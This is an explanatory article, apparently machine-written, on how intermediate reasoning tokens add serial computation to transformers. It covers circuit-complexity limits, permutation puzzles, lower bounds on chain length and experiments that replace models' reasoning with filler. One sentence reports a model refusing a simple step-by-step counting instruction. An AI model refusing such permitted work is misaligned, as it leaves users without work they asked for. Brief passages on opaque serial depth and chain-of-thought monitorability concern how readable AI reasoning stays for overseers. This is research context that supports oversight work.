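# Intermediate tokens as extra computation in transformers, and when longer reasoning makes answers worse

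## How a transformer generates text, and why intermediate tokens might help

Nearly all of today's leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer generates text in small pieces called tokens and does roughly the same amount of computation for each one. Before it answers a question, it can also generate tokens that are not part of the answer, such as worked steps, notes, checks and false starts. These intermediate tokens raise accuracy on many problems, especially in mathematics and programming. The common explanation is that they give the network extra computation of a kind it cannot do within a single token. This explanation combines claims about the network, the problems and training, which researchers can test separately.

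### One forward pass

A token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Software splits the text into tokens before the network receives it. How the text is split can matter a good deal in arithmetic. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) put spaces between the digits of their sums so that each digit became a separate token.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) defines exactly how a transformer picks the next token. The network turns each token, together with its position in the text, into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. At every position, each head computes a similarity score between the vector there and the vector at each position up to and including it. The head divides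 each score by the sum of the scores and uses the results as weights to average information from those positions. The rest of the layer combines the heads' averages with the position's old vector to produce a new one. After the last layer, an output function uses the vector at the final position to pick the next token. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, ending in one new token.

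A transformer layer can process all positions at the same time, but a step that needs another step's result has to wait for a later layer. Layer 7 uses what layer 6 produced at the same position or earlier ones, and nothing from layer 7 returns to layer 6 during the pass. If each layer counts as one step, a 48-layer network can perform at most 48 steps in a row that each depend on the one before. A longer text gives the network more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers.

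The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps that must happen in sequence because each needs the result of the one before. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a language model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as written reasoning. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a standard transformer's opaque serial depth is proportional to its number of layers if written tokens count as interpretable and the vectors inside the network do not.

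### What a generated token adds

To produce more than one token, the model appends each new token to the text and runs again on the longer text, a process called autoregressive generation. Merrill and Sabharwal represent the model as a function f that maps any text to its next token. If fᵏ(x) is the text after k steps, starting from the question x, then fᵏ⁺¹(x) is fᵏ(x) with the token f(fᵏ(x)) added at the end.

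The second run can reuse work from the first. Each token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so adding a new token doesn't change them. In each layer, the software stores two vectors for every earlier token: a key, which later positions use to compute the similarity score, and a value, which goes into the weighted average. Engineers call this store the KV cache. *Beyond Speedup* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model then computes keys and values only for the newest token and attends to the stored ones for earlier tokens.

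The cache therefore passes on a great deal of earlier work that never appears in the text, but it does not lengthen the chain of dependent steps. When the model processes a new token, layer 31 can use what layer 30 computed for an earlier token, but layer 1 cannot. In a standard transformer, information from later layers can return to earlier ones only through generated text, because each generated token is fed back in as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a diagram of the information flow. This route is narrow, since a vector at the top layer can hold thousands of numbers but only one choice from the vocabulary is fed back.

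For example, suppose someone asks for only the result of 347 × 286, which is 99242, and each digit is a token. The model has to produce the first 9 before any other digit. A rough estimate isn't good enough even for that digit, since rounding 347 up to 350 gives 100100, which starts with a 1. So the pass that produces the first digit must do most of the multiplication, including the carries, inside the model's layers.

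Now let the model write out its steps:

347 × 6 = 2082
347 × 80 = 27760
347 × 200 = 69400
2082 + 27760 = 29842
29842 + 69400 = 99242

Each pass here requires little computation. The passes that write the fourth line do not need to multiply, because 2082 and 27760 are already in the text and attention can retrieve them. If we count each digit and sign as one token and ignore spaces and line breaks, the five lines take 68 passes, while the answer alone takes five. The 68 passes also run in sequence, and later ones use what earlier ones wrote.

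The example shows how intermediate tokens can help, but a network with enough layers and the right training can compute a product of this size in one pass. Current models can do far more than that without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an analysis from September 2026, puts the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completes half the time without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work.

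### In what sense the computation per token is fixed

Lilian Weng's essay *Why We Think* gives a rule of thumb that a transformer performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it generates. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Some models use only a fraction of theirs for any one token, and then only that fraction counts. A model that uses 8 billion parameters per token therefore performs about 16 billion operations for each token, whether it is a comma or the first digit of the answer to a hard multiplication. Writing 2,000 tokens before the answer takes about 32 trillion operations. Because the model can't lengthen an ordinary pass, it can apply more computation to a problem by making more passes, one for each token it generates.

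The attention computation for each new token grows with the length of the text, because the model has to compare that token with every stored key. Xing and colleagues describe this growth as linear, so a token at position 10,000 needs about ten times as much attention computation as one at position 1,000. The extra computation happens within the same layers, so it doesn't add serial depth.

The other qualification is that looped transformers send their vectors through some or all of the same layers more than once before producing a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, describes a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that runs its 22 layers twice and so has an effective depth of 44. In other designs, a trained component sets the number of rounds for each token. In September 2026, Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra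 model* that OpenAI had used looping for part of GPT-6 Astra, and that safety researchers feared a drift towards reasoning that nobody can read. Raschka considers the looping highly likely but notes that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Looping raises the limit on the depth of computation in a pass, but there is still a limit if the number of rounds has a set maximum.

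### From scratchpads to reasoning models

An intermediate token is any token between the question and the final answer. When the model generates these tokens itself, usually as readable reasoning, they make up its chain of thought, or chain for short. A filler token is an intermediate token, such as a dot, that is fixed in advance and carries no information about the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used rows of dots as a control to separate the effect of more computation from that of written steps.

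Researchers had been training models to write intermediate steps in ordinary language since at least 2017, as Wei and colleagues point out. In December 2021, Nye and colleagues proposed a "scratchpad" and trained models to write out long addition digit by digit. For 29 + 57, the model writes one line for 9 + 7 with its carry, another for 2 + 5 plus the carry, and then the sum. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, the larger models could also add some numbers of nine and ten digits, while models without a scratchpad failed completely on these. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues got a similar effect without training models to write the steps. They put eight worked examples into the prompt, and the largest models wrote out their steps in the same style. The accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The method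 did not help small models, and it did not help on problems that take a single step.

From 2024 on, developers used reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of reasoning. In this method, the model tries many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) presented o1, which solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. The earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) then described a training method in detail. Its experimental model, R1-Zero, was rewarded for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but not for the content of the reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer.

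A reasoning model is a language model that has had this training and so writes a long chain of thought before it answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports evidence that reasoning models use about as much of their depth in each forward pass as the base models they started from, and that the gains come from longer contexts.

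Products built on these models usually let users set a thinking budget, a limit or effort setting that controls how many tokens the model spends on reasoning. Willison (2025) found an example in the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The word "think" in a request set a budget of 4,000 tokens, "think hard" set 10,000, and "ultrathink" set 31,999.

### The argument in five premises

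The case for intermediate tokens as extra computation is seldom laid out in full. Put together from the works above, it runs as follows.

1. One forward pass allows only a few dependent steps. Nye and colleagues offered this as part of the reason why language models of their day did badly at executing algorithms. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of computation, the network cannot spend more on a harder problem before it has to produce the answer.

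2. Each generated token adds a pass and a written record. The new pass starts again from the first layer, with the latest result in its input. The record means that the network does not have to hold every intermediate result in its internal vectors, and for this reason Korbak and colleagues describe the chain as a form of working memory.

3. Some tasks need more dependent steps than one pass has. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples include following a simple machine from state to state as it reads a string of symbols, and finding out whether a route connects two points in a network. Under standard assumptions about classes of circuits, no transformer that answers at once can solve these for inputs of every length.

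4. Training teaches the model to use its tokens for those steps. Room for 2,000 tokens is only room, and a model could fill it with anything. The premise is that a reward for correct answers leads the model to fill it with steps that the answer needs. OpenAI describes o1 in these terms: through reinforcement learning, it learned to split hard steps into simpler ones, to correct its mistakes and to change its approach when one failed.

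5. Longer reasoning therefore gives better answers. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with the computation it spent on thinking, on a logarithmic scale, so that each further gain took a multiple of the computation before it. When DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's responses late in training, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, accuracy and response length both jumped. Thinking budgets depend on this premise too, since a user who pays for 31,999 tokens instead of 4,000 expects a better answer in return.

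## Serial steps that generated tokens make possible

The first three premises concern what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, so researchers can test them with mathematical proofs. They usually compare the transformer with a circuit, a simpler model of computation whose limits are better understood.

### Circuits and the limit on one pass

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops, in which each gate receives bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way to the output. Gates on the same level can work at the same time, so a circuit's depth corresponds to serial depth, the time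 it needs even with unlimited parallel hardware.

A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem in general takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by a family whose circuits have the same depth for every n and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n. The circuits may use all four kinds of gate, and a gate may read any number of inputs. Even with constant depth, these circuits can sort, and they can multiply and divide whole numbers of any length.

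Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one forward pass stays inside TC⁰ if the network works with logarithmic precision. For a text of n tokens, this means that each vector takes up at most c·log n bits, where c is a constant. A vector of that size can point to any position in the text but cannot store the whole text. The proof turns the network into a circuit one layer at a time:

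1. A function of c·log n bits fits into a lookup table, because that many bits can take only nᶜ different values. A circuit of depth 3 can hold the table, with NOT gates on the first level, one AND gate for each row and one OR gate for each bit of the result. Such tables replace the similarity scores, the weighting of each position and the work that a layer does after attention.
2. Copies of these tables serve all positions at the same time. They make the circuit wider but no deeper.
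3. Attention also has to add up n numbers, one from each position. A table for that would be far too large, but circuits with majority gates can add n short numbers in constant depth.

If the addition takes depth s, one layer takes depth 9 + 2s, and a network of d layers takes depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d. This formula does not depend on the length of the text, so the depth is constant, as TC⁰ requires.

The result does not depend much on the exact precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to precision far beyond anything practical. Real hardware uses 16 or 32 bits per number however long the text is. For that case, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a tighter limit called AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. They also noted that earlier proofs round a sum once at the end, whereas computers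 round after every addition. They closed this gap for fixed-point numbers but not for floating-point numbers of logarithmic precision.

### Five cups and a light switch

Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, 4 and 2, 1 and 4, and finally 2 and 5. To find cup A, a model can write down the arrangement after each swap:

Start: A B C D E
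Swap 1 and 3: C B A D E
Swap 3 and 5: C B E D A
Swap 4 and 2: C D E B A
Swap 1 and 4: B D E C A
Swap 2 and 5: B A E C D

Cup A ends in position 2. Each line depends only on the line above and one swap, so no single forward pass has to compute anything difficult. The number of lines grows in proportion to the number of swaps.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use a version of this puzzle with balls as an example of a problem that a single pass probably cannot solve for lists of every length. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out that a series of swaps can produce any rearrangement, so the puzzle is as hard as composing arbitrary permutations of five objects. In the 1980s, the complexity theorist David Barrington proved that this problem is complete for NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve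 with depth proportional to log n. "Complete" means that a very shallow circuit can translate any other problem in NC¹ into the cup puzzle. If TC⁰ contained the puzzle, it would therefore contain all of NC¹, and most complexity theorists believe that it does not. Merrill and colleagues show that less artificial tasks also contain the puzzle, including following a chess game from a list of from-and-to squares and running code that swaps the entries of a list.

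In a similar problem, a light switch replaces the cups and a string of ones and zeros replaces the swaps, with 1 meaning "flip" and 0 meaning "leave it". The light ends up changed if the string has odd parity, meaning an odd number of ones. A model could write down the state of the light after each symbol, as with the cups, but it doesn't have to, because only the number of ones matters. A circuit can test all at once whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, at least three, and so on. The number is odd if it is at least one but not at least two, or at least three but not at least four, and so on up to the length of the string. This takes a handful of levels for a string of any length.

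Part of the difference is that the order of the swaps matters. If cup A starts in position 1 and someone swaps positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3, it ends in position 3, but in the opposite order it ends in position 2. Order alone doesn't make the puzzle hard, though, because it also matters with three or four cups, which a constant-depth circuit can handle. Permutations of up to four objects, unlike those of five, can be broken down into a fixed number of counting problems like the light switch.

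### What chains of different lengths add

In their later paper on chain of thought, Merrill and Sabharwal treat the number of intermediate tokens as a resource, like running time, and ask what the model gains as that number grows with the input length n.

A chain of logarithmic length adds very little to what a transformer can compute. For an input of a million tokens, the chain would have about 20 tokens, or some fixed multiple of that. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with such a chain can solve only problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory, and they found no concrete problem on which the chain would help. Li and colleagues explain that short chains add little because there are so few of them. With a vocabulary of two tokens, only about a million chains of length 20 are possible, so a circuit can try all of them in parallel, check each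 one against what the model would have generated, and keep the one that matches. The fixed-point networks in their proof can therefore still solve only problems in TC⁰ when given short chains.

A model whose chain grows linearly with the length of the input can simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. The cup puzzle is an automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement, and the swaps are its symbols. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the model reads the whole input and then writes one state per token. At each step, the newest token gives the current state, an attention head fetches the next symbol from the input, and the rest of the layer looks up the new state in a table. Fetching the right symbol is difficult because the heads can compute positions only as fractions whose denominators change from token to token, so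 the same position looks different at different points in the text. Merrill and Sabharwal convert each fraction into a vector of length one in a way that cancels the denominator, so two vectors are equal exactly when their positions are equal.

The same device lets the model simulate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a general computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The model writes one token per machine step. Each token records only the new state, the symbol just written and the direction of the next move. To read the tape at the current position, the model adds up all the moves so far and finds the latest token written at that position. A chain of t tokens can carry out any computation that takes a Turing machine t steps. A chain that grows with the square of the input's length is long enough to decide whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way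 links. With chains of polynomial length, the model can solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. It can't solve any others, because a computer can run all the model's passes in polynomial time.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits. With T intermediate tokens, a transformer can simulate any circuit of T gates, where each token is the output of one gate. The vectors that mark positions in the text store the wiring, which specifies the next gate and where its two inputs are. Attention fetches the two values, and the rest of the layer applies the gate. A single pass of a 48-layer network built this way could not compute a gate 900 levels deep in the circuit from the original input. Once the gate's inputs are in the text, one pass is enough, because writing a result back into the input resets its depth to zero, as Li and colleagues put it. A number of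 dots polynomial in n cannot take the model out of TC⁰, because a dot fixed in advance carries no result.

Both constructions differ somewhat from a standard transformer. Li and colleagues need a different network for each input length, because the position vectors encode the circuit's wiring. Merrill and Sabharwal use one network for all lengths, but they change how it rescales its vectors and assume each head spreads its attention evenly over the best-matching positions.

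Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the five-object permutation problem. The models solved it with a chain, but without one their accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than picking one of five numbers at random. To test whether the chain helps only by giving the model more to learn from, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same partial results at the positions of the input, where the models could not read them back as text. These models could add numbers modulo 7 at moderate lengths, a counting problem like the light switch, but they could not solve the permutation problem. The benefit on this harder problem therefore came from reading written results back in, as the second premise requires.

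### How many tokens a problem needs

These constructions show that a chain of a certain length is enough, but they don't rule out a shorter one. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves lower bounds on the length for several problems, in an idealised network where each attention head attends to only the highest-scoring position. In such a network, the chain must grow at least linearly with the input for parity, the middle digit of a product, the median of a list and routes in a directed graph. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture.

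For parity, Amiri and colleagues fix some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend mostly to those bits. Every vector in the network then depends on at most c of the remaining free bits, where c does not grow with the length of the input. Fixing the free bits that affect the first token of the chain determines that token, and repeating this for each later token determines the answer. If the chain is much shorter than the input, many bits are still free at that point. Flipping any one of them would change the parity but not the answer, so a chain that short cannot be correct on every input. The argument also covers majority, the problem of deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, because it can determine the model's answer while nine tenths of the bits are still free, and the fixed tenth is too small to determine the majority.

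In training experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, the models could skip some steps of the running parity but still had to write down about every third one. Parity is in TC⁰, so a single pass could in principle compute it without any written steps. In practice, transformers learn it badly on long strings. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to parity's sensitivity to every bit, which requires the weights to be exactly right, and training rarely finds such weights. The middle digits of a product are hard to learn for the same reason. When Amiri and colleagues trained a model to multiply 12-digit binary numbers without a chain, it got the digits at both ends right but failed much more often on those in between. The number of steps in the school method grows with the square of the number of digits, but they found a chain whose length grows only slightly faster than linearly.

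Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, suspect that language models often fail because too little information gets from one part of the text to another. Their idealised model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), splits the input in two at an arbitrary point. The second part receives a summary of the first, limited to *a* bits, and can also fetch up to *b* individual tokens from it. The summary cannot depend on the second part, just as a transformer's computation at earlier positions cannot depend on later ones. Both sides otherwise have unlimited computing power. A problem is easy in this model if fixed values of *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length.

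Majority is hard in the BAPO model, even though a circuit can solve it with a single majority gate. Suppose that the first part has 500 bits. It may contain anything from 0 to 500 ones, and the answer can depend on the exact number, which takes 9 bits to send. Longer inputs need more bits, so no summary of fixed size is enough for all of them. The cup puzzle is easy in the BAPO model, because seven bits can identify any of the 120 arrangements however many swaps there have been, but it is probably outside TC⁰. TC⁰ limits depth but lets one gate read the whole input, while the BAPO model limits how much information crosses the cut but not how much each side computes. A real network has both limits to some degree, so it may be unable to solve a problem that is easy in one of the models.

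*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) extended the model to chains of thought. It proved that majority, finding routes in a directed graph, and three-way matching each need a number of tokens at least proportional to the length of the input. In three-way matching, the task is to find two numbers in a list that add up with the last one to a multiple of a given number. Majority needs this many tokens, even though the count itself is short, because later tokens cannot affect how the network processed earlier ones, so the summary of the first part never changes. Each extra pass can only fetch more individual tokens, at most b of them, so most of the first part never gets across unless the number of passes grows in proportion to the input.

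| Problem | Constant-depth circuit (TC⁰) | Chain needed with hard attention | Chain needed in the BAPO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | exists | at least linear | none |
| Majority | exists | at least linear | at least linear |
| Five cups | none, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | at least linear | none |
| Route in a directed graph | none, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | at least linear | at least linear |

A model can solve some hard problems by generating far fewer tokens than the input contains. For example, if each entry in a list points to another entry, Tomlinson and colleagues' model can follow k of these links by generating at most k tokens, no matter how long the list is.

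Tomlinson and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, on their three hard problems with up to 101 items. With reasoning turned off, accuracy soon fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in line with the length of the input. GPT-5.2 used far fewer tokens on problems that are easy in the BAPO model, and their number often levelled off, which suggests that it wasn't simply writing more about longer inputs. When it had to reason in its visible answer within 50 or 100 words, accuracy on matching and routes dropped as the inputs grew. With a limit of 200 words, accuracy was nearly perfect at 101 items, so the model's unrestricted reasoning was much longer than necessary.

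The assumption of a small, fixed bandwidth is the weak point. A vector of several thousand numbers can easily hold a nine-bit count, and nothing in the architecture forces a network to send less. The evidence for the assumption is that trained models fail where it predicts, but models with better training may not.

### How far the theorems reach

The weights in these constructions are chosen by hand, so, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, the constructions don't show that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps. This objection applies to the benefits of a chain but not to the limits on a single pass, which hold for all weights and therefore for any training method. When Tomlinson and colleagues told GPT-5.2, with its internal reasoning off, to count ones step by step, it often refused or jumped straight to a wrong total, even though the method was simple.

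Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, can teach a one-layer transformer to track successive permutations of five objects by writing out each state. As far as they know, this is the first such guarantee for a problem outside TC⁰, assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The trained model can solve problems longer than those in training, but only up to a fixed multiple of their length, because irrelevant parts of a longer text draw attention away from the relevant ones. Training the model on its own solutions can raise this limit, doubling the length of the problems it can solve at each stage.

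Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied which chains a model can learn from short examples and be guaranteed to continue correctly at much greater lengths. They proved that with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking positions, such chains solve only problems in TC⁰, so the gain shown by the expressivity theorems disappears. The model has to find the right earlier item in an ever longer text, and it cannot do this reliably unless each item has a unique label. If the vocabulary may grow with the problem, so that every item gets its own label, the guarantee extends to anything a Turing machine can compute. Huang and colleagues' proof also uses a growing set of labels, so the two results don't conflict.

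Kraus and colleagues trained small transformers on five-object problems of length up to 30. Models whose chains had labels still worked on problems about 1.7 times as long, and they did even better when the chain also recorded each change of value. The form of the steps matters as well as their number. In both papers, the training data contained correct worked steps. A model rewarded only for its final answer has to discover such steps itself.

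Another objection is that the separation between TC⁰ and NC¹ is unproved. According to Merrill and colleagues, nobody had shown unconditionally by 2024 that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰, and Kraus and colleagues still treated the separation as a conjecture in April 2026. If the classes are equal, a constant-depth circuit could follow the cups. The bounds for hard attention and for the BAPO model would still hold, but they apply to networks whose communication may be more limited than a real transformer's. Amiri and colleagues also cite a 2024 proof by Chen, Peng and Wu that a chain helps ordinary multi-layer transformers apply a series of functions one after another. That proof relies on limits to communication instead of the circuit conjecture. The third premise would therefore be weaker without the conjecture, but it would still have support.

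The most serious practical objection is that the limits are asymptotic. They rule out a fixed-depth network that works for inputs of every length, but Merrill and Sabharwal note that such a network may still solve the same problems easily when the input is short. For the cups, a network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, instead of following the swaps one by one. This takes only ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. If each round took four layers, a 48-layer network could do 12 rounds, enough for 4,096 swaps in one pass. Small transformers trained without a chain do not seem to find this solution easily, but depth alone does not rule it out at the lengths people actually use.

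The limits also concern exact solutions, but a model that is right 95% of the time may be good enough for its users. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) therefore examines how accurate a shallow circuit can be on a problem, rather than whether it can solve the problem exactly.

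## What a model can still do without its chain of thought

*Ceiling of a Task*, by Jiashu He, Jinxuan Fan and colleagues, gives an upper limit on what a transformer can do without its chain of thought and compares trained models with that limit.

### Ceilings between chance and perfection

Here, a shallow circuit is one from a TC⁰ family. He, Fan and colleagues fix a depth and a limit on how fast the size may grow with input length, then define a task's ceiling as the share of random inputs that the best circuit within those limits gets right. They need the limits because, at any one input length, a large enough circuit could store every answer in a table.

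In the cups example, the ceiling on accuracy can be above chance and still be low. Suppose each move is a random rearrangement of the five cups instead of a single swap. All 120 final arrangements are then equally likely, so a blind guess is right one time in 120. A shallow circuit can do slightly better. Every rearrangement takes either an even or an odd number of swaps, and the circuit can count the odd rearrangements, as it did with the light switch. Whether that count is even or odd determines which half of the 120 arrangements contains the answer. A guess within that half is right one time in 60, which is the ceiling for long lists.

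If every move takes an even number of swaps, such as passing three cups round in a circle, only 60 arrangements can occur. The total number of swaps is then always even, so knowing whether it is odd or even doesn't help identify the arrangement. The accuracy ceiling is again 1/60, but here that is the same as guessing at random.

*Ceiling of a Task* distinguishes three degrees of seriality:

- A task is inherently serial if every family of shallow circuits gets some inputs wrong. This is the sense in which Li and colleagues used the term.
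- It is average-case serial if every such family gets at least a fixed fraction of long inputs wrong, as in the puzzle with 120 arrangements.
- It is maximally serial if no shallow circuit does noticeably better than guessing on long inputs, as in the puzzle with 60.

The degree also depends on which inputs occur. Suppose that in nearly every list, at most three moves change the cups' positions. A shallow circuit can pick out those moves and combine them. The puzzle is still inherently serial, but the ceiling on a model's accuracy without a chain is close to 1.

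The value 1/60 depends on a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, in which shallow circuits must fail at every sufficiently large length, not just at infinitely many lengths. The conjecture says only that shallow circuits fail on some lists. To show that they fail on almost all lists, He, Fan and colleagues build on a 2013 result by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola and disguise one list as another. Between consecutive moves, they insert a random shuffle and its exact reversal, then merge the shuffle into the move before and the reversal into the move after. With one more random shuffle at each end, the new list looks completely random, but the original list's result can still be recovered from the new one's. If a shallow circuit beat guessing even slightly on random lists, running it on many disguises of the same list in parallel and tallying the answers would give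 a shallow circuit that finds the right arrangement for every list, which the conjecture rules out.

At constant precision, a single forward pass stays inside AC⁰, and parity replaces the cups as the example of a hard task. Without a chain of thought, the model's accuracy on parity is at most one half plus an amount that vanishes as the input gets longer. The proof doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture.

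### Necessity, Depth and Locality

A fixed number of sequential passes is still equivalent to a shallow circuit, because each pass has constant depth and so their total depth is constant. Three theorems follow, and they hold for any transformer with logarithmic precision, however it was trained. The conjecture matters only for quantifying the upper limit.

If a model's chain of thought is replaced with tokens that don't depend on its content, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling for a shallow circuit. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and an experimenter swaps them for 5,000 dots before the model answers. The forward passes that wrote the reasoning no longer influence the answer. The answer now comes from a simple procedure that produces the dots and a final pass that reads them with the question, which together form a shallow circuit.

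**Depth.** A shallow circuit cannot even approximately reproduce the chains of a model whose accuracy exceeds the ceiling. The distance between two sources of chains runs from 0, when they produce the same chains equally often, to 1, when they have no chain in common. The theorem shows that the distance between the model and any shallow circuit is at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model that solves 90% of the five-cup puzzles with 60 arrangements, it is at least 0.88. If a shallow circuit writes the chain instead, Necessity implies that accuracy falls to the ceiling or below. Changing the source of the chains can lower accuracy by at most the distance between the two sources, so that distance must be at least as large as the drop. A successful chain must therefore be built over a number of rounds that grows with the input, though the theorem does not give the rate of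 growth. He, Fan and colleagues conjecture that n moves need at least about n/log n tokens.

Once the chain of thought is complete, the model needs only one more forward pass to produce the answer, or a few if the answer has several tokens. A shallow circuit can therefore compute the answer from the question and the chain. Any computation that a shallow circuit can't do has already happened by then. This is true even if a person can't understand the chain.

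### Small networks on puzzles with known ceilings

To compare these bounds with trained networks, He, Fan and colleagues used the five-cup puzzle, which has 60 arrangements, and two controls that also have 60 possible answers. One control amounts to moving a hand round a dial with 60 positions, so the answer is a sum modulo 60. The other combines even rearrangements of four cups with a dial of five positions. Shallow circuits can solve both controls exactly, so the ceiling for both is 1.

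Four-layer networks learned to write the running result after each move and then the answer. With five cups, their accuracy was 1.000 at every length up to 128 moves. When filler tokens, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the chain, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about the same as guessing (1/60, or 0.0167). Other networks, trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, scored 71% to 80% on lists of 32 moves with their chain and about 1/60 without it.

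The agreement with the theory is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy also fell to 1/60 on the dial, where the theory allows perfect accuracy. If a network has always copied its answer from the last line of a chain, training has not required it to learn another way of finding the answer. The theorem sets only an upper limit on accuracy without the chain, so any lower result is also consistent with it.

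Networks that never had a chain give better evidence about depth. They were trained on the running result at every position, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues, and answered in one pass. On five cups, networks with two layers kept track of about 8 moves, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110. The two-layer figure was the same at every list length. An eight-layer network cannot follow 110 moves at one per layer, so it must combine several moves in parallel, perhaps as the pairwise method described earlier does. One pass can still follow only a limited number of moves, but that limit is higher than the number of layers suggests.

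These networks also show that training can fall far short of what a network is able to compute. At 128 moves they solved the dial completely but got the four-cup control right only a quarter of the time. They had learned the part of the answer that counting gives and guessed among the four remaining possibilities, although a shallow circuit can compute the rest.

*Ceiling of a Task* also tried shorter chains, in which the network wrote only every second running result, or every fourth, and so on. Accuracy stayed at chance with all of these, and only a chain with one step per move worked. Leaving out steps probably took away the training signal, since networks trained on the final answer alone also learned almost nothing, even on the dial with eight moves. A lack of depth cannot explain the failure, because a four-layer network that can track 30 moves in a single pass has more than enough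 depth to combine two. In the parity experiments of Amiri and colleagues, by contrast, networks could leave out about two steps in three.

### Erasing and shuffling the chains of reasoning models

The same study posed the puzzles in words to Qwen3 models, open models from Alibaba with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described an object, a list of rotations and a table of what each rotation does. The model wrote up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, then gave its answer with either that reasoning or the same number of filler tokens in its context. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, with its own reasoning and with filler. The last task was to count marked items in a text.

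| Task | Ceiling | 4 items: chain | 4 items: filler | 8 items: chain | 8 items: filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cups | 1/60 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Dial | 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Four cups and dial | 1 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Parity | 1 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Counting | 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.38 |

He, Fan and colleagues expected filler to barely hurt performance on the dial, the four-cup control and the counting task, but they report that it did. The first row is also weak evidence for the ceiling, because Qwen3-32B failed without its chain of thought on lists of only four moves, while a two-layer network trained on the puzzle can follow eight. Something other than a lack of depth must have stopped Qwen3-32B. Perhaps it had never learned to look up several rotations in a table at once.

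The experimenters then tested four models on mathematics, using MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Three models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The fourth was Qwen3-32B, which they also tested on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. They let each model finish its reasoning, overwrote that reasoning, and made the model complete a line that began with "Final Answer", with no way to start reasoning again.

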